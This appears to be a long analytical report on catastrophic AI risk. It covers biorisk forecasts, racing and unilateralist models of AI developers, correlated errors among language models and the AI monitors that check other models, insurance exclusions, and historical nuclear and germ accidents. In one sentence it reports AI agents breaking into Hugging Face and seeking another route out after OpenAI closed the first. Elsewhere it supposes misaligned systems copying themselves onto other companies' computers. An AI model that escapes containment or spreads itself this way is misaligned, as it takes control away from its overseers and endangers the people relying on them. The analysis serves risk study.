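In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those figures amount to about 3% and 14%.

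In Parry and colleagues' survey, forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned how little AI had helped beginners in the trial. Their estimates varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, so the answers are not forecasts of deliberate misuse alone.

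*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The author equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

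The trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign of such a large effect, but its results don't rule one out. In the trial, 6.6% of participants without AI succeeded. An increase of ten percentage points would multiply that rate by about 2.5, which is just inside the trial's confidence interval, so an effect of that size looks unlikely for mid-2025 models but remains possible. The trial also used different people and tasks, so it can't test the assumption directly.

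### What the absence of a mass-casualty attack shows

No terrorist or criminal group is publicly known to have killed hundreds of people with AI's help. This suggests that such attacks are not common, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. Suppose the yearly risk of a terrible epidemic is either 0.3%, because AI makes no difference, or 1.5%, because it makes a large one. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.1% in the first case and 95.6% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should still give the second a probability of 49% after those three years. The second case would become half as likely as the first only after about 57 years without such an epidemic.

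Past attackers also had weaker tools than those in the latest tests. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and all the cyber cases in its 2026 review involved less capable models. Investigators may not always detect an attacker's use of AI, especially if the attacker ran an open model on his own computer.

High test scores are weak evidence of real harm because a test usually measures one ability, while an attacker has to succeed at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the theory right, a 5% chance of doing the practical work and a 5% chance of avoiding the police. His overall chance is one in 800. An AI that makes him perfect at theory raises it only to one in 400. Scores are stronger evidence in hacking, where an AI agent can carry out most of the attack, than in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory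 work.

Repeating the trial with current models, both with beginners and with small groups who have some training, would give the most informative new result. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only about 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated it in 2026. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the beginners with AI succeeded, the estimate would rise to 1.3%.

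A trial of the same size would very probably detect a jump from 5% to 25%. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 5% to 10%. A trial of trained groups could be more informative, because terrorists can recruit people with degrees and give them time to practise, as Aum Shinrikyo tried to do. If trained groups failed even with the best current models, that would be much stronger evidence against the fear of AI-assisted bioterrorism than another failure by beginners.

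## How the number of developers changes the probability and size of losses

Adding developers changes both the chance that at least one has a serious accident and the damage that each accident does. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* developers avoid an accident that year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one has an accident is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% for three developers, 10% for ten and 26% for thirty.

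Risk accumulates over years as it does across developers. Three developers who each run a 1% risk per year for ten years also have a 26% chance of at least one accident between them, so keeping the number of developers small delays an accident more than it prevents one. The delay is valuable if people use it to lower each developer's annual risk.

Merging three companies' projects, each with a 1% yearly risk, makes the total risk lower only if the merged project's yearly risk stays below about 3%. If its risk quadrupled to 4% because it no longer had rivals to criticise it, the merger would increase the danger. The total also depends on how risky any new company is. If a fourth company with a 10% risk joined the original three, the total would rise from about 3% to 13%.

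These figures are based on a fixed risk for each developer. In practice, that risk depends on what the developer believes about the danger and on how much competitive pressure it faces.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can cause harm even if they all want the best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can start a project that affects everybody. Each member estimates the project's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A harmful project therefore happens if even one member overestimates its value badly enough. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.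 The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the project's true value is −1, a single actor has a 16% chance of overestimating it by enough to proceed. With *N* actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is 58% for five actors. The table shows the chance that at least one actor proceeds with a harmful project, for three degrees of harm.

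| Actors able to launch | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% | 4% |

The unit is the typical size of an actor's error, so the curse is strongest when actors' errors are large compared with the harm. If everyone could estimate the danger of a new AI system fairly accurately, even thirty developers would rarely launch a terrible one. But estimates of the risk from misaligned AI differ enormously, which suggests the first column is more realistic.

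The model assumes that every developer acts for the common good. Companies also hope to make money, which may raise all their estimates of the project's value. If this motive adds half a unit to each estimate, the chance that at least one of five developers launches a project with a true value of −1 rises from 58% to 84%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is for each actor to set a higher threshold for the project's estimated value before going ahead, because if nobody else has acted, the others probably estimated a lower value. Under their assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors and a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody launches the harmful project falls from 50% to 9%. A good project, with a true value of +1, would still go ahead 94% of the time.

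Another remedy is a majority vote. If five actors vote on the project with a value of −1 and respect the result, it goes ahead only 3% of the time, compared with 16% if one actor decides. Adding people who can judge a project therefore makes the world safer, as long as they can't also launch it alone, which would make the world more dangerous. Outside evaluators meet this condition because they aren't developers.

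The curse can also block a good plan that needs everyone's consent. Suppose five companies consider a pause whose true value is +1, and any one of them can prevent it by refusing. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, builds on this to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. This is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for irrecoverable losses, because the historical record contains only actions that humanity survived.

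### When competition makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which developers cut precautions despite knowing that this is dangerous. There are *n* teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

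A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. Lower safety also adds to the risk of disaster, but the team bears that risk only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each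 is less likely to win, so each has less reason to guard against the disaster its win might cause.

When teams know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by undercutting it.

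The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster in every case compared, and halving the enmity between teams always lowers it. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting precautions would win the race. The risk is usually highest when teams know everyone's capability, though this can be safer than knowing only their own when skill and enmity both matter little.

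Adding teams usually raises the danger, but it makes a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Adding teams does not have this effect when they can see one another's capabilities.

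Today's developers come closest to the last row of the table, since public tests show roughly where each company stands and the lead typically lasts weeks. But in the model, the race ends when one developer wins, and nothing the losers do afterwards matters. Real companies release one AI system after another and can lose customers or face lawsuits if a system does harm. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would make little sense in such a race. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes raise the danger than for predicting how large it is.

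The model is also not an argument against opening companies to inspection. The harmful information in the model is about how capable a rival is. A company might feel less pressure to cut its precautions if it learned that its rivals were taking proper ones, but the model doesn't include this possibility.

### How much one failure destroys

The models so far cover the number of accidents but not their size. If one AI system serves everyone and has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 1. Ten independent systems that each serve a tenth of the people, and each have a 1% chance of losing 10, have the same total expected loss. Having ten systems raises the chance of at least one loss from 1% to 9.6%, but a loss of 100 would require all ten to fail, which has a chance of one in 10²⁰. Three or more would fail in only about one period in 9,000.

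On these assumptions, people who fear an irrecoverable loss should prefer the ten systems, although there would be far more accidents. If one region's system failed, the other nine regions could help it.

The opposite conclusion follows if any one failure destroys everything, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a superintelligence that nobody controls. With ten systems, the chance of losing 100 is then 9.6%, so spreading AI among more developers raises the expected loss from 1 to 9.6.

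In intermediate cases, most failures stay local but some spread to everyone. If a single system's failure would always affect everyone, replacing it with ten independent systems lowers the chance of total loss only if fewer than about one in ten of their failures spread. With five systems, the limit is about one in five. Faults in medical chatbots would probably spread far less often than this, but failures would exceed the limit if the AIs copied themselves onto other companies' computers and seized control of them. A person can therefore sensibly want many suppliers of ordinary AI but very few developers of superintelligence.

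Even when failures stay local, the benefit of spreading development across several developers depends on their systems failing independently. Each of the ten systems may still have about a 1% chance of failure, but if part of that chance comes from a shared cause, such as a common training method or supplier, all ten will fail together when that cause occurs.

| Share of each system's risk from the shared cause | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing everything |
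|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Even a small shared cause creates most of the chance of losing everything. At 10%, that chance is already one in a thousand, and replacing the ten systems with a hundred smaller ones wouldn't lower it, because the shared cause would affect all hundred. At that point, people who want to prevent a total loss should look for what the systems have in common instead of adding more.

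If any single system's failure would cause a catastrophe, shared causes of failure make a catastrophe less likely, because ten systems that can only fail together create one chance of catastrophe instead of ten.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured how much of the risk of a serious accident comes from causes that developers share. Researchers have tested whether language models give the same wrong answers, which indirectly indicates how different the models are.

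*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, the leading developers' models are becoming less useful as backups for one another as they improve.

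Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. If the firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation about 20% got none, so the firms' choices clearly weren't independent. Correct judgements could explain part of the overlap, because some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuited to the job.

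The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI "judges", models that decide which of two answers is better. On one set of questions, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. On a second set, about safety, the frontier judges' advantage in accuracy largely disappeared and the difference between the correlations was smaller.

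Correlation between models' errors matters for safety because developers use AI models to monitor other models. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. This rises to 1.6% with a correlation of 0.07 and to 4.8% with a correlation of 0.42. A developer might therefore gain more from a somewhat weaker second monitor that makes different mistakes than from another frontier model.

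Shared errors also limit the benefit of voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The weaker models' votes also lowered the majority's accuracy, so shared errors may not fully explain why it did worse than the best model. The 3% figure for a vote among five developers depended on their errors being independent. If all five made exactly the same errors, a vote would be no more accurate than one developer's judgment.

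*ClinEdge* (2026) found a milder pattern in medicine. It compared seven AI systems in pairs. On average, both systems in a pair passed or both failed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with an expected 66.8% if they failed independently. But the shared failures were serious. All seven systems failed 11 of the 32 patient cases, and on one hip X-ray they all overlooked the same second fracture.

Some pairs of models share fewer errors than others, and comparing their writing may help identify them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress well as a pair. After correcting for the characters each model tended to use, they compared these results with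 the models' errors on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086.

Differences in the meaning of the answers barely affected the score, so two models can appear to disagree and still have the same blind spots. The study doesn't establish that choosing dissimilar models would make a system more reliable, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

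All these results come from tests with right and wrong answers, and some questions are hard for every model. A real accident also depends on how a company configures, monitors and uses its model. These practices may vary between companies more than the models do, or less, as when competing developers relied on the same testing contractor. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that developers fail independently, but not to show which row of the table on shared causes is correct.

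### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

Mistakes and deliberate acts have both already caused large failures of this kind in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already installed it.

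The NotPetya attack of June 2017 also arrived through an update. Hackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military, broke into the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used. They sent its customers malicious software that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. The software then spread by itself through the networks of international companies, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

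The two estimates cover different things, so the ratio between them is less informative than how the damage happened. In both cases, thousands of organisations trusted software updates from one supplier, so a harmful update could reach all of them. CrowdStrike's faulty update affected only its customers' machines, and repairing them restored access to the data. The attackers behind NotPetya designed it to spread beyond M.E.Doc's customers and to make recovery difficult, so it did enormous harm even though M.E.Doc was a much less prominent company. Concentration increases the damage from both error and malice, but an attacker can also look for the supplier whose failure would do the most harm.

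*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the CrowdStrike outage to illustrate what a defect in a widely used AI model could do. Such a defect might be easier to undo than CrowdStrike's, because most customers use a model that runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can switch them all back to the previous version. That helps only if somebody notices the defect quickly. A crashed computer is obvious, but a model might give slightly wrong medical advice for months before anyone notices.

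CrowdStrike's failure was an avoidable mistake. The company had sent this type of update to all its customers at once, and began releasing them in stages after the failure. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A single developer can get much of the benefit of spreading risk by releasing a change to a few customers before the rest. A staged release wouldn't work against a misaligned system that behaved well until it had spread widely.

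### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. If the clients all use one AI model, and all lose $1 million when it fails and nothing otherwise, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Each additional client who uses the same model adds $1 million to the payout in that year.

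In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once, according to CSIS. That month the Financial Times reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley had proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Chubb, another large insurer, has agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients, according to Marketing AI Institute. In a guide for its customers, Chubb warns that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic".

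Standard exclusions followed in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional clauses that insurers can add to business liability policies. Together, they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when these arise from generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests.

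The industry is less alarmed than these numbers suggest. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but many insurers may never do so. The insurer AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called the exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

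Insurers also have reasons for caution unrelated to simultaneous failures. They have little data on what AI losses cost, they often can't see how a client uses AI, and lawsuits over copyright and chatbots are multiplying. The three standard clauses exclude single injuries as well as widespread ones, so Chubb's exclusion of widespread incidents is much better evidence of concern about common-cause failure than the total number of filings. Even Chubb's exclusion doesn't show how likely such a failure is, since most insurers have not yet calculated that.

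Existing cover is small. Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI think the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions. Private insurers have refused similar risks before. In the United States they would not insure nuclear power stations on terms the industry could afford, so Congress created a federal scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957. It created another for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Nuclear accidents are mostly errors and terrorism is deliberate, but in both cases one event could produce more claims than insurers could pay.

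## Error and intent in other technologies, and what AI experts estimate

People made serious mistakes with nuclear weapons and germs, and attacked one another with them, long before capable AI existed. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, offers a way to sort such dangers, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. The urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

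"By default" refers to a world like the present one, where the police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

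Bostrom describes one kind of black ball as a technology with a hidden danger, whose first users cause a disaster that nobody wanted. For example, a physics experiment might start a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. To illustrate another kind, which he calls "easy nukes", he imagines that the physicists of the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which small groups can't make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. Bostrom also considers structural dangers, in which a technology tempts powerful countries to strike first or leads millions of people each to do a little damage.

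To prevent easy nukes, Bostrom considers policing thorough enough to stop anyone, anywhere, possibly by watching everybody all the time. That would do little against a surprise, because the people who cause it are authorised experts doing their jobs. Bostrom doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes him saying that arguing for this is not a primary purpose of his paper.

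### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nitrogen fuse. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this almost certainly would not happen. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

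In 1946, after the United States had exploded several bombs, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin reported that the energy losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. They acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later told her that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was causing on an average day. This comparison leaves out future generations.

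A later calculation, for the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo, was wrong. The United States tested the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, but the explosion's fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's crew died within seven months, and some of the islanders later developed cancers.

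The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the scientists had got one of these two major calculations right and the other wrong. He concluded that nobody should stake humanity's future on calculations with that record, though he didn't claim that the atmosphere had a 50% chance of catching fire. After Castle Bravo, physicists could measure what lithium-7 does and correct their figures, but if they had been wrong about the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct the error.

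Physicists sometimes have better evidence of safety than calculation. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom discussed the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, and noted that cosmic rays already cause collisions at far higher energy densities than any accelerator then in use. The Earth has survived many such collisions, but no natural event provides similar evidence about superintelligent machines.

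Both calculations concern error, but most deaths from nuclear weapons have been deliberate. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 100,000 people. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed a few dozen people at first, and a group of United Nations agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people.

A nuclear war could also start by mistake, and error and intent would then be hard to separate. Bostrom observed that large arsenals ready for immediate launch carry an unavoidable risk of accidental war, and that a government may even make its own weapons harder to control on purpose, using the risk of an accident as a threat to make an enemy more cautious.

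### Accidents and attacks with germs

In biology, the worst accidents have killed more people than the attacks by terrorists and lone individuals.

| Event | Did anyone intend harm? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza outbreak, 1977 | Probably not | About 700,000, by a common estimate |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No, but the plant made weapons | At least 66 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax spraying, 1993 | Yes | None |
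| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks, 1994 and 1995 | Yes | 22 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Yes | 5 |

The 1977 influenza virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly, so one that had spread among people for 27 years should have changed a great deal. Most virologists therefore think somebody had kept it in a freezer. It mainly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to similar strains in childhood.

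Scientists disagree about how the virus got out. It may have escaped from a laboratory, though Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied this at the time. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, thought a failed vaccine trial more likely. An outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had made many countries worry about this kind of flu, and researchers trying to prevent a pandemic may have caused one by giving people a live virus that they had not weakened enough. Under either explanation, the release was an error by skilled people. Few experts believe that the virus was a weapon.

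A secret military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was drying anthrax spores. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote that a worker removed a clogged filter and left a note, but his supervisor didn't copy it into the logbook. The next shift started the machines without a filter. Spores drifted over the southern edge of the city, and animals died up to 50 kilometres away.

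Anthrax killed 13 times as many people in the Soviet accident as in the 2001 attack, partly because the Soviet government was hiding a weapons programme. It blamed contaminated meat and kept the truth from its own doctors. In 2001, American officials knew within weeks that they were dealing with anthrax, and advised about 10,000 people to take a long course of antibiotics. The accident could also have been worse, because the wind could easily have blown towards the more crowded centre.

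In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, the cult with the trained virologist, sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. It had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, and the neighbours noticed only the smell. The cult did much more harm with sarin, a chemical weapon that can't reproduce or spread from person to person.

The FBI concluded that army scientist Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself before the evidence could be tested at trial. If the FBI was right, the most effective of these biological attackers was an insider at a government laboratory who already had the skill and materials through his job.

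### What the comparison supports

The record with pathogens supports the view that well-trained people who mean no harm can do more damage than terrorists. It also fits Amodei's argument that attackers have mostly lacked skill. Aum picked a harmless strain, but similar groups may avoid that mistake if AI gives them the skill.

The comparison also depends almost entirely on the 1977 flu, which accounts for more than 99.9% of the accident deaths in the table. Without it, the table has 66 deaths from accidents and five from germ attacks, or 27 from attacks if sarin is included. If Covid-19 came from a laboratory, it would far outweigh all these cases combined, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. Because a single event can outweigh all the others, a total from a few decades is weak evidence about the next few.

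Secrecy makes the numbers less reliable too. Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility for Sverdlovsk only in 1992, 13 years after the leak. Laboratories have reasons to hide smaller accidents, and police have reasons to keep quiet about plots they have stopped, so both are probably undercounted.

The table's most important omission is governments that used germs deliberately. During its war in China, Japan spread plague, cholera and other diseases, and some historians put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands. The Sverdlovsk leak was a developer's mistake, but the plant existed because the Soviet Union wanted weapons that could kill people. It was making biological weapons there despite having signed a treaty banning them. History gives some reason to fear laboratory accidents more than terrorists, but much less reason to fear accidents more than states.

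Scientists can also make a deliberate attack easier without meaning to. Bostrom described Australian researchers who were trying to make a virus that would stop mice from breeding. They accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice they infected and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work, although experts suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. No one died, but the publication gave a starting point to anyone who wanted to make such a virus.

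None of these technologies acts for itself. Anthrax spores drift on the wind, and a flu virus spreads and evolves, but neither can look for a laboratory's weak points or hide from the people trying to contain it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face searched for a way out and went back to the internet after OpenAI had closed their first route. A comparison with germs may therefore understate how far a mistake with AI could go. But developers can switch off the computers a model runs on, at least while they still control all the copies, which was impossible with the 1977 flu.

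### What 272 experts estimated

With so little history to rely on, researchers have asked experts for their judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study held between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

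Each expert assessed only those of the 24 listed risks that they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less measurable damage on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

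The experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and one in which they take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Misuse, misalignment or accident |
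| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Deliberate misuse |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Partly deliberate, partly structural |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Developer error, on one view |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Structural |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Mostly unintended |

For misalignment, Saeri and colleagues report a fall of eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual. Their category for ordinary safety failures, "lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that don't work reliably. It is not among the five risks with the highest average severity, but the experts gave it, and every other risk on the list, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic measures. One expert wrote that this could happen if fragile AI ran essential infrastructure or defence systems without a backup.

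The experts' estimates were 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, which are deliberate misuse, and 17% for misalignment, a difference too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% for misalignment. Partly different people also judged the two risks, since 84 experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and 125 claimed knowledge of misalignment.

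Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories also overlap. They put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if misuse, misalignment or an accident could equally cause it. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The risk with the highest probability on the list therefore doesn't support either side, because it includes the outcomes each side fears most.

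For the same reason, the percentages can't simply be added together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, but they were not asked how much those risks overlap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, it might be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

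In the second scenario, the experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the risk from competition by 58%, from misalignment by 47%, from weapons and cyberattacks by 43% and from power centralisation by 39%. One expert, who thought that industry could easily reduce competition, pointed out that no company wants an AI version of Three Mile Island, because of the regulation that would follow. Another considered power centralisation hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are also in the best position to profit from it. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

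The experts mostly agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for acting on nearly all the risks, including those where someone else intends the harm. One expert compared developers to social media companies, which don't write false stories but are best placed to stop them.

### How far to trust the numbers

There are good reasons to suspect that the estimate of a one-in-five risk over five years is too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than other experts, and the respondents judged only the dangers they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and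 0.35%. The stricter threshold explains some of the gap between those estimates and one in five, but probably not all of it.

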